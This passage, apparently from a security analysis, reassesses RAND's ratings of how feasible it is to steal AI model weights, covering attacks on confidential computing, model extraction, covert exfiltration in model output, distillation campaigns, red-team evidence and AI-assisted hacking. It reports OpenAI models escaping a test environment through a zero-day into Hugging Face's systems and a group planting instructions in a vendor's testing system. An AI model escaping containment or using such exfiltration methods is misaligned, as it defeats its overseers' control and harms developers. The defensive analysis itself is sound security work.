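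That puts the USB route on the top rung, though the evidence doesn't show whether the attackers were OC4 or OC5. RAND scores reaching such networks 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, and "linked to a state" fits both. The number of failed attempts is also unknown. One expert told RAND that classified networks that test themselves for leaks had about 300 unintended communication events a year, so a patient attacker may not need a clever technique.

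### Breaking protected hardware

While a model runs, its weights are in the computer's memory, where whoever controls the computer can normally read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor keeps the data in memory encrypted and can give remote customers a signed statement, called an attestation, that the protection is on. RAND includes confidential computing in SL4, the level meant to stop standard state operations. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities.

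Since 2025, academics have broken confidential computing several times, and some of the attacks were very cheap. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built a device for less than 50 euros that extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers. The attack, called Battering RAM, needs brief access to the server's motherboard and leaves no trace.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out a similar attack on newer servers for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted the attestation key, which an Intel processor uses to prove that it is genuine, from a machine with fully updated protection. With that key they could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, even under Nvidia's version of the technology for AI chips. A developer that relied on the attestation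 could send its weights to a computer that an attacker can read. The attack also requires control of the core of the operating system and takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*) replaced the bulky equipment used in earlier attacks on this type of memory with a small, low-cost board that runs at the server's full speed and can be installed in minutes.

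Three other attacks need no device. *Mior* (2026) lets anyone who controls an AMD server's host software read and change the server's protected data. *SKYFALL* also recovers protected data from AMD processors, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted a root secret from an older AMD server chip.

| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Brief access to the motherboard | Under €50 |
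| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Access to the server's memory and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 |
| Extraction of AMD's root secret | May 2026 | Software only | Not stated |
| DDRop | September 2026 | A few minutes to install a device | "Low-cost" |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the host software | Software only |
| SKYFALL | 2026 | Privileged software on the machine | Software only |

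The manufacturers say they never promised to stop the physical attacks. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no update can change how current processors encrypt memory. These processors will therefore remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

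RAND scores the penetration of physical hardware security at 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. These results do not overturn those scores, because an attacker who can afford the equipment still has to reach the server. A $170,000 attack fits only the budgets of OC3 and above, while even an amateur can afford a €50 device. Suppose that device works 90% of the time and an outsider has a 10% chance of reaching the right machine with the necessary control over it. The outsider's chance of success is then at most 9%, which scores 1 whatever the device costs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) makes the same point about guarded data centers, which resist these attacks better because someone has to install the device by hand.

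The rating of 1 is harder to defend for OC3, which includes insiders. KU Leuven names data-center maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to the motherboard. If a technician has a 50% chance of reaching the right machine unobserved and a 60% chance of being willing to go ahead, the chance of success with the same device is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 27%, which rates a 2.

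An attacker who runs the building already has physical access to the hardware. RAND counts on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model on its own machines, among the settings in which weights need protection. A developer that sends its weights to a customer abroad and trusts the processor to keep them secret is relying on the same guarantee that these researchers broke. There seems to be no public case of anyone stealing model weights this way, but it would be reckless for that developer to wait for one before guarding against the attack.

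### Recovering a model from its answers

The experts RAND consulted described model extraction as anything from very easy to obviously infeasible. Its scores are 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5.

In 2016, researchers recovered the exact weights of a simple statistical classifier through its public interface. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in 2024, reports recovering the final layer of two small commercial OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. It estimates that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

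This demonstration was on a production system, but it recovered only the final layer. In a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 12,000 numbers for each token, that layer would contain 1.2 billion weights, or 0.12% of the total, which is too little to run the model. The method also relies on a property that the other layers don't share, and no public work seems to recover the rest of a large production model from its answers.

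RAND cites the result but still gave amateurs a 1. That is puzzling, because RAND's scoring rule counts partial progress toward the weights, twenty dollars is well within an amateur's budget, and the method is public. The experts were presumably rating theft of the whole model.

### How much protection size gives

An attacker who has broken into a server may also have to take the weights out in small pieces, hidden in the model's ordinary output. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much time such a thief could save by compressing the weights first. Their model of the theft has two equations:

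T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

P(success) = (1 − p)ᵀ

T is the number of days needed, M the size of the weights, and c the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the output each account receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. Each day, the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft.

If p, the thief's daily chance of being caught, is 1% and the theft takes 100 days, the thief succeeds 37% of the time. Compressing the weights to a sixteenth of their size cuts the time to about six days and raises the chance of success to 94%. This moves the rating on RAND's scale from 2 to 5, but only for the last step of a theft by someone who is already inside.

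Brown and colleagues achieved the sixteenfold compression on a model with 1.5 billion weights. After retraining on about 0.01% as much data as the original training used, the model's accuracy on a standard exam was only 1.6% lower than before compression. A thief could easily do that much retraining. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed roughly tenfold and retrained much less, did worse, scoring 48.5% on the same multiple-choice exam, on which guessing gives 25%. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but they infer this from numerical errors in the weights, not from exam scores. It is unclear whether a frontier model would still be worth stealing after such treatment.

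Laboratory results can also favor the defender. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a way of checking that a model's answers are the ones it should have produced, which leaves little room to hide stolen data in them. On an open model with 30 billion weights, the check slowed this kind of theft at least 200-fold. They calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If this slowdown and the sixteenfold compression both held for the same model, the theft would take at least 12 or 13 days. A rating based only on the compression paper would therefore be too high, at least for a developer that had installed the check.

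### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

Distillation is the clearest case of a technique that has been seen in use but still scores low. RAND gives it only a 2 for OC3 and OC4. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

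The advisory is one side's accusation, and parts of it are imprecise. Its list of the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. R1 came out in early 2025, before either of those was available, so the list must cover later versions of DeepSeek's models or contain mistakes. The general claim has better support, because the American developers can see the traffic on their own systems. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One outside researcher estimated that those exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 totaled 6.4 billion tokens.

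At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 150 to 400 billion tokens used in these campaigns would cost $1.5 million to $4 million, or $0.5 million to $1.3 million for each of the three companies. That is close to the OC3 budget ceiling of $1 million, although training a new model on the answers costs much more.

Whether this evidence refutes the score of 2 depends on what counts as success. RAND describes the aim of such attacks as access to the weights or "a functional equivalent", but doesn't say for this row how equivalent the result has to be.

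| What counts as success | Public evidence | Plausible score for OC3 and OC4 |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the original weights | None, since distillation produces different weights | 1 |
| A model that matches the original | No clear case | 1 or 2 |
| A better model than the company could have built alone | Repeated campaigns by several companies, though nobody has measured the gain | 4 or 5 |

The published 2 makes most sense as a rating of the middle row, and read that way, the advisory doesn't refute it. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was well behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws, and suggests that Moonshot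 may have trained it mostly on answers about other subjects. One model's results don't settle this, and a company that collected different answers might close the gap.

The Chinese companies presumably care most about the bottom row of the table. CNAS argues that distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't helping them. It is reasonable to infer that it does help, but CNAS concedes that nobody outside can measure the gain. A clean test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that analysts don't have. The ladder doesn't show the gain either, because it records only whether attackers use a technique.

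Distillation isn't weight theft in the ordinary sense, and the technique isn't improper in itself. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation, and the US agencies object that the Chinese companies broke the developers' terms of use. The practical differences between distillation and weight theft matter more than the label. A thief with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, while a distiller gets only an imitation of what the model is willing to answer. The two also need largely different defenses, because locked servers and vetted staff don't stop a paying customer from asking questions.

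RAND was right to include the row, because a developer can lose much of its lead even if its weights are never stolen. But the score needs its own definition of success. Without one, readers could take the 2 to mean that distillation is rare or that most attempts gain nothing, and either conclusion would be badly wrong about the six companies.

### Dismissing a paper and overreacting to one

A laboratory attack may be a real threat even if nobody has seen it in use, as an example in RAND's appendix shows. In 2008, academics showed that a weakness in MD5, a formula for fingerprinting digital files, allowed them to create a fake version of an authority that vouches for websites. In 2012, investigators discovered that an operation had exploited the same kind of weakness to forge a Microsoft certificate and spread malware called Flame. Attackers were therefore using this kind of weakness within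 four years of the demonstration, and probably sooner, because the operation had been running for a long time when investigators discovered it.

Judgments that an attack costs too much to be a threat also go out of date. Chuang and colleagues found that services that relied on confidential computing often argued that physical attacks needed a carefully controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. The $170,000 estimate seemed to support this argument until someone tried to carry out an attack for less.

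The opposite mistake is to treat every attack described in a paper as a threat. RAND mentions thousands of published papers on side channels, such as identifying passwords from the sound of typing. A security team that responded to each of them would have no time for routine work such as installing software updates.

Data on ordinary software flaws give some idea of how likely a demonstrated attack is to be used. Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied flaws published between 2009 and 2018 in *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020). Attackers were known to have exploited only about 5% of them. About 13% of all the flaws had published exploit code, but only about half of the exploited flaws did.

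Out of 1,000 flaws, about 130 had public code and about 50 were seen in real attacks, with some 25 in both groups. Attackers were therefore seen using roughly one in five flaws with public code, against about 3% of the others. A public demonstration goes with a much higher chance of real attacks, although most demonstrated flaws were never seen in use. Part of this link may exist because people also publish code for flaws that attackers are already using.

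These percentages are a poor guide to how top-tier states behave. They count only detected attacks, most of which probably come from criminals choosing among easy targets. Software vendors also fix most published flaws, which gives attackers a reason to move on to others. The memory weakness behind TEE.fail, however, will remain until developers replace their servers. A state that wants one company's weights can take years to decide whether a published attack is worth adapting.

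How seriously to take a paper also depends on how much the developer could lose. Suppose someone has a 3% chance of successfully using a demonstrated attack against a developer. To prevent a $500 million loss, the developer could justify spending up to $15 million on a defense that blocks the attack completely. For a $5 million loss, the limit is $150,000, and the developer should probably spend the money on a more ordinary defense.

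A developer rarely has to judge papers one at a time. RAND's SL3 calls for dedicated machines for the weights and routine, meticulous sweeps for unauthorized devices. Dedicated machines would remove the shared chip that *GPUBreach* needs, and careful sweeps would make it harder to leave a device like Battering RAM or DDRop in place. Both measures would probably also help against later versions of these attacks. The software-only attacks need a separate defense because there is no device to find.

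## What red teams, penetration tests and security reviews can check

A developer that reads about a laboratory attack can hire people to find out whether the attack would work on its own systems. In a penetration test, testers look for weaknesses in an agreed set of systems, often for a week or two and with the security staff's knowledge. A red team pursues a goal, such as reaching a particular file, by any route the contract allows, and usually only a few people at the target know about the exercise. In a security review, reviewers read documents, inspect settings and interview staff, then compare what they find with a list of requirements, without attacking anything.

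### From a test result to a score

To check the score of 4 that RAND gives OC2 for social engineering, someone would hire one capable professional, allow several weeks and $10,000, and provide no initial access. The tester would use only social engineering, and would succeed by getting a useful step closer to the weights. A single test gives only a yes or a no, so estimating a rate takes many tests, ideally at different companies with average security. Success at seven of ten companies would be a rate of 70%, in line with the published 4.

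For other attacks, the comparison needs a correction because real attackers, unlike hired testers, may decide not to try. If testers talk their way into half of the data centers they try, but only 30% of real criminals would risk arrest to do the same, the chance of success as RAND defines it is 15%. That scores a 1, whereas the testers' 50% success rate would score a 3.

Test results need a similar correction when testers get a head start. Testers often begin with an employee's laptop so that they don't spend the whole exercise getting in. If they reach the important servers from there 70% of the time, and a real attacker has a 50% chance of getting such a laptop, the attacker has a 35% chance of reaching those servers. That lowers the rating from 4 to 2.

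The published scores describe an average company, so testing one frontier laboratory can't refute them. Testing does give that laboratory its own scores, which are more useful to it than the published ones.

### What governments and banks have published

The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes some of the most detailed accounts of red-team exercises. In 2022 its team attacked a large critical infrastructure organization that had requested the exercise. The team sent phishing emails, took over workstations at two sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones. Multifactor authentication kept it out of one sensitive system, and it ran out of time before it could reach another. CISA described the organization's security as mature, but the defenders did not notice any of the team's activity, including actions meant to provoke a response, such as sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive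 data out of the network.

The exercise shows that a security program can look good in a review and fail to detect an intruder. A company might still notice the theft of a whole model, because a gigabyte is only about a thousandth of a one-terabyte model.

In another exercise, which CISA described in November 2024, the red team first tried social engineering. It sent tailored emails to 13 employees, and one employee ran two malicious files, but a control that the team hadn't known about stopped both. The team then found a hidden access program that an earlier security tester had left on a web server, and used it to take over the network. An analyst who recorded only that the red team succeeded might wrongly raise the score for social engineering.

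CISA also attacked a federal agency without notice in early 2023, imitating a foreign state. It got in through a server with a known, unpatched flaw and, separately, through phishing. CISA didn't tell the agency's security staff for about five months. The break-in through the server fits the rating of 5 that both classes of state attacker get for unpatched software, though it is evidence from only one agency.

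None of these reports gives a success rate, and CISA chooses which exercises to publish. In CISA's annual statistics for fiscal 2022, which cover 121 assessments, the use of valid accounts made up 54% of the successful attempts. That figure doesn't show how often attackers who try valid accounts succeed, which a feasibility score needs.

Banks have the most developed testing schemes. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, launched in 2014, one firm studies who would realistically attack a particular bank and how, and testers then carry out those attacks on the bank's live systems. The European Central Bank's framework, TIBER-EU, works similarly. EU law now requires selected financial firms to undergo such a test at least every three years, with at least 12 weeks of active attack. If the testers get stuck, the few insiders who know about the exercise can give them a "leg-up", such as a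 working account, so they can test the next barrier.

TIBER-EU tests have no pass or fail, and the detailed results stay confidential. The Bank of England publishes only common weaknesses, such as poor control of accounts and staff who fall for deceptive messages. These summaries help banks decide what to fix, but analysts can't calculate a success rate from them. As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have published a red-team report on the security of its weights that gives the team's size, time and success rate.

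One physical test did produce a success rate. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, sent investigators with bomb components into ten high-security federal buildings. They got past the guards at all ten, with components that had cost less than $150. This result is hard to compare with RAND's score for evading physical access controls, which is 1 for every class up to OC3 and looks far too low beside it. The investigators only had to get through the screening at the door of buildings that admit visitors. Getting into a locked server room is a different task, and leaving with terabytes of data is much harder than carrying a bag in.

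### How many failures it takes

Failed attacks are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success each time, the boundary between a 1 and a 2 on RAND's scale. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is

P(all fail) = 0.8ⁿ

Ten failures in a row would happen 11% of the time and 13 would happen 5.5% of the time. Only with the fourteenth does the figure fall below 5%, the usual standard for calling a result unlikely to be luck. The same calculation works for the other scores:

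| Score to rule out | Lowest success rate in its band | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 2 |
| 4 | 60% | 4 |
| 3 | 40% | 6 |
| 2 | 20% | 14 |

The formula also works in reverse. After ten failures and no successes, the highest success rate compatible with the results at the 5% standard is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A developer that has beaten ten red teams in a row therefore can't tell whether the attack deserves a 1 or a 2. If the model is dangerous enough to justify more testing, the developer needs 59 failed attacks in a row to show that the chance of success is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

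Successes are more informative at the low end of the scale. If the true chance were 20%, two successes in two attempts would happen only 4% of the time, so that result is enough to reject a score of 1. Mixed results are the least informative. With five successes in ten attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%, which includes part of every band on the scale.

Even a few tests can help where experts disagree strongly. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to an expert who puts a syndicate's chance of success at 10% and another who puts it at 90%. One failed test should raise the weight on the first expert to 90%, and a second failure should raise it to about 99%. If the experts had said 30% and 50%, two failures would only move the weights to 66% and 34%.

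All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which they seldom are. If 30% of companies have some weakness and testers can always exploit it, the true success rate is 30%. But a team that attacks one company 14 times has a 70% chance of failing every time, because 70% of companies don't have the weakness. Repeated tests of one laboratory measure its defenses against that team in that month, and a new hire, supplier or server can make the result out of date.

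### What a small team can't show

A commercial penetration test by one or two people over a few weeks resembles an OC2 operation. A 12-week red-team exercise is closer to OC3, even if the testers imitate a particular country's hackers. Both fall far short of an OC5 operation.

Because the classes are nested, a route that works for a small team should also work for every stronger class. If three testers can reach the weights in a month, an intelligence agency presumably can too. But a small team's failure is little evidence that stronger attackers would fail. If an OC3-sized team fails 14 times, the developer can be more confident of stopping criminals, but hardly more confident of stopping the NSA or its Chinese counterpart.

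A large AI company could easily pay for a $10 million exercise, the budget ceiling for OC4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on how developers protect their internal models, notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. But the money wouldn't buy a state's stock of zero-days, its access to telephone networks or its legal cover. A realistic test of the two right-hand columns needs help from a government, which would have to risk exposing some of its tools.

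Contracts and the law also normally prevent testers from bribing or blackmailing employees, breaking into their homes, intercepting their calls or attacking a supplier that hasn't agreed to it. Several of these are among the routes RAND rates highest for OC5. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of success by hacking, 50% by recruiting someone and 40% through a supplier, and these chances are independent. Its chance of success by at least one route is 79%, but a test limited to hacking would suggest 30%.

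Testers can be arrested even when their client has authorized the test. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire inside a county courthouse, although the state's court administration had hired them to break in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. After a case like that, a careful firm will probably ask for narrower rules, and its clients will see fewer successful break-ins during tests.

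Some features of tests can make attacks look easier than they are. Testers don't risk prison, may receive internal documents, and may be given a leg-up past a barrier that would have stopped a real attacker. But strong attackers have people, time and methods that testers lack, and this almost certainly affects the results more.

### The December 2026 reviews

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as the source for the ratings. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report,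 and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly since.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". News accounts of the reviews nevertheless say that the companies can keep out criminals, which is what SL3 means. A company just below SL3 hasn't met that standard.

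Anthropic's objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low. Reviewers without internal access can miss failures as well as defenses that a company keeps quiet about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic itself overlooked. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting switched off the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, on platforms that roughly 50,000 people could use. It also switched off the logging of suspicious messages. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off, and didn't consider those platforms as a source of risk. The filters don't protect the weights, but a reviewer who relied on Anthropic's documents would have missed the failure too.

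Anthropic's own account of its security is also close to the reported rating. According to Faisal, its August 2026 risk report says that sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days are outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer meets that bar. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so Anthropic may not be claiming all of SL3, depending on how sophisticated an insider must be to be excluded.

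A single level also doesn't show how uneven a company's defenses are. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged the leading companies to be broadly at SL3 several months before the newspaper's report. It found that Anthropic had adopted an SL4 measure that lets only approved programs run, and had limited how fast data can leave its network, though through network controls rather than the hardware that SL4 requires. The levels are cumulative, so a company with several SL4 measures can still be below SL3 if it lacks one basic control. The reported ratings don't show which controls were missing, so outsiders can't tell whether the two companies are weeks or years from SL3.

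Rosen's proposed remedies suggest that part of the gap will take years to close. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) lists them as isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can reach. All of these could slow research. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies, which would also help reviewers check defenses against what states actually do.

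The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers and found very weak protection against espionage. Insiders know things that documents leave out, but those who agree to talk may be the most worried.

### Break-ins that nobody commissioned

Real incidents provide evidence about routes that a testing contract would exclude. In April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the group got in through an outside contractor's access on the day the limited release began.

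The Next Web, drawing on Anthropic's August report, describes what may be the same incident. A few contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data, or breached the company's core networks.

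The attackers in this incident could use the model but not copy it, and apart from collecting its answers for distillation, they had moved little closer to the weights. The incident is more worrying as a test of detection, because a thief who went unnoticed for two weeks could finish a theft that takes a day, though not one that a check on the model's output had slowed to 200 days.

Anthropic also conceded that, before April 2026, a hostile applicant could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. This is some evidence against RAND's rating of 1 for OC3 attackers planting an employee, although a vendor's staff would normally have much less access to the weights than Anthropic's own.

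Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more deliberate attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. A Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously attacked hotel booking sites obtained an AI vendor's keys to several companies' models by planting instructions in the vendor's automated testing system. The group then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching the Claude model, all of which failed.

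The dozen failures came from one group trying different routes, so each route may have failed only once, and a single failure rules out only success rates above 95%. The formula's 22% upper limit for a dozen failures therefore doesn't apply. The group also wanted to use the model and may not have been trying to steal its weights. The successful attack on the vendor is more useful for a grid, because it shows criminals exploiting an AI-specific weakness to get real credentials.

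Smaller teams have had some success against AI developers. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. A team of three is closer to OC2 than to a crime syndicate, so if their access led toward the weights, the break-in should count as evidence against OpenAI's defenses for every class from OC3 up.

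In some recent incidents, the attacker was an AI model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment through a zero-day and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. No one planned the intrusion as a test of Hugging Face's security, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of RAND's attacker classes.

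## Revising a rating when attackers' tools change

RAND's experts rated attackers before any AI model was known to have broken into a company's production systems on its own. RAND describes the scores as estimates of feasibility at the time and warns that it might change substantially for some attacks, so a score that was right in 2024 can be wrong now.

### The rows RAND expected to change

RAND put an asterisk beside seven of the 38 rows to show that the nature of those attacks could change very rapidly. Two are social engineering and password cracking. The other five are the AI-specific vectors: flaws in machine-learning software, tampering with machine-learning components, prompts that make a model run an attacker's code, model extraction, and distillation.

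The likely reasons for a score to rise depend on the route. Language models can write convincing messages to employees, more computing power makes guessing passwords faster, and attacks on AI systems are so new that nobody knows their limits. Social engineering already scores 5, the maximum, for the three strongest classes of attacker, so only its scores for amateurs (OC1) and lone professionals (OC2) can rise. Scores for model extraction could rise for every class.

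The four rows about exploiting flaws in ordinary software, including the two on zero-days, have no asterisk. In hindsight this looks like a clear omission. In a forecast of AI's effect on cyber threats up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected the most significant development to be AI that helps people find software flaws and turn them into working attacks.

### A worked update

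Suppose an analyst thinks that an attack succeeds 10% of the time, which is a score of 1. The analyst holds this belief about as firmly as if it came from ten trials with one success. Then five relevant new trials take place, and three succeed. The simplest way to revise the estimate is to pool the old trials with the new ones:

New estimate = (m × k + s) / (k + n)

Here m is the old estimate, k is the number of trials that estimate counts as, s is the number of new successes and n is the number of new trials. The result is (0.1 × 10 + 3) / (10 + 5), or about 27%, so the score rises from 1 to 2.

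Statisticians call the starting belief a "prior". The new trials alone would suggest a rate of 60%, and the prior pulls the estimate down. How far it does so depends on k:

| What the prior is worth | New estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trials | 46% | 3 |
| 10 trials | 27% | 2 |
| 50 trials | 15% | 1 |

The same five trials can therefore justify three different scores. RAND didn't publish a k for each cell, but it did describe where experts disagreed, and an analyst could use that as a rough guide. For example, k could be high for amateurs who exploit old software, where opinions were close, and low for states that use side-channel attacks.

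The new score is also uncertain. Under a beta distribution, the usual choice for an unknown success rate, there is a 30% chance that the true rate is below 20% and the old score was right. There is also a 12% chance that the true rate is above 40% and the new score is too low. Six more failures in a row would bring the estimate down to 19% and the score back to 1.

### What counts as a relevant trial

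A trial is fully relevant if its attacker, target and measure of success match the definitions RAND gave its experts, and if the attacker uses the route that the row describes.

An attempt should count only if the analyst would also have heard about it had it failed. The break-in at OpenAI by three researchers from Hacktron doesn't meet this condition, although it was a real attack on a leading developer. Repeated attacks on one target, such as red-team tests of one laboratory, should together count for little more than a single attempt.

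Most evidence meets only some of these conditions. An analyst can count a trial that meets only some of them as a fraction of a trial. If each of the five trials above counts as half, the new estimate is (1 + 1.5) / (10 + 2.5), or 20%, which is on the border between a 1 and a 2. The judgment about relevance can matter as much as the results, so an analyst should make it before seeing them.

### AI-assisted hacking and the zero-day row

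RAND gives OC1 a 1 and OC2 a 2 for finding and exploiting individual zero-days. The three stronger classes already score 4 or 5, so new tools matter most for the two weakest.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. This is direct evidence that an AI model can carry out such attacks. But a score requires the success rate for one operation on a budget of $1,000 or $10,000, which can't be calculated from a list of successes.

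*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the AI research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months).

The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organizations may have found more flaws just because they searched more. In curl, a free software library whose code people had already checked heavily, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

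An attacker must both find a flaw and exploit it, so the effect of better exploitation depends on how good the attacker already is at finding flaws. Suppose an amateur has a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw. If an AI model raises the chance of exploiting it from 20% to 80%, the combined chance rises from 4% to 16%, and the score stays at 1. But Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. If the amateur's chance of finding one is already 60%, the same improvement raises the combined chance from 12% to 48%, and the score from 1 to 3.

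Amateurs couldn't simply sign up for Mythos Preview, so the June review was better evidence of what they might soon do than of what they could already do. By autumn, attackers were making serious use of AI agents. Martin (2026) reported on November 24, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools originally designed for red teams with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These tools worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively and cost little to run at scale.

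The agency added that none of the weaknesses was new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. These findings support raising the scores in other rows, such as exposed credentials and unpatched software, where amateurs already score 3, but give no direct reason to change the zero-day row.

Lower costs could still raise a zero-day score if an attacker can afford more attempts. Suppose each search for a flaw costs $500 and has a 5% chance of leading to a successful attack. An amateur with $1,000 can pay for two searches and has about a 10% chance of success. If the price falls to $50, the same money buys 20 searches and the chance rises to 64%, a score of 4. This overstates the attacker's chance, because 20 searches of the same company's software with the same model will tend to miss the same flaws.

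### The December 2026 test

A newer result makes it harder to justify leaving the row unchanged. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best result was Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network.

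The median attack run also fit within the several days and $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur. It took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, and it took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

Zero Energy is only partly relevant to the zero-day row, though. The models devised new techniques, but that doesn't necessarily mean they found a flaw the vendor doesn't know about. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which an amateur would have to get around. No security staff were responding to the attack, and an important Windows protection was off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

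An analyst might reasonably count Zero Energy as half of one successful trial, no matter how many runs the models completed. Its effect depends on how much weight the 2024 rating should still carry. The pooling formula assumes that the true success rate stays the same, so old trials are as informative as new ones. When attackers' tools change, the old rating describes a different attacker and should count for less. If it loses half its weight each year, a rating that counted as ten trials in mid-2024 counts as about two by December 2026. The table starts from the midpoint of each RAND band.

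| | OC1 | OC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10% (score 1) | 30% (score 2) |
| Updated estimate if the old rating is worth ten trials | 14% (score 1) | 33% (score 2) |
| Updated estimate if the old rating is worth two trials | 28% (score 2) | 44% (score 3) |

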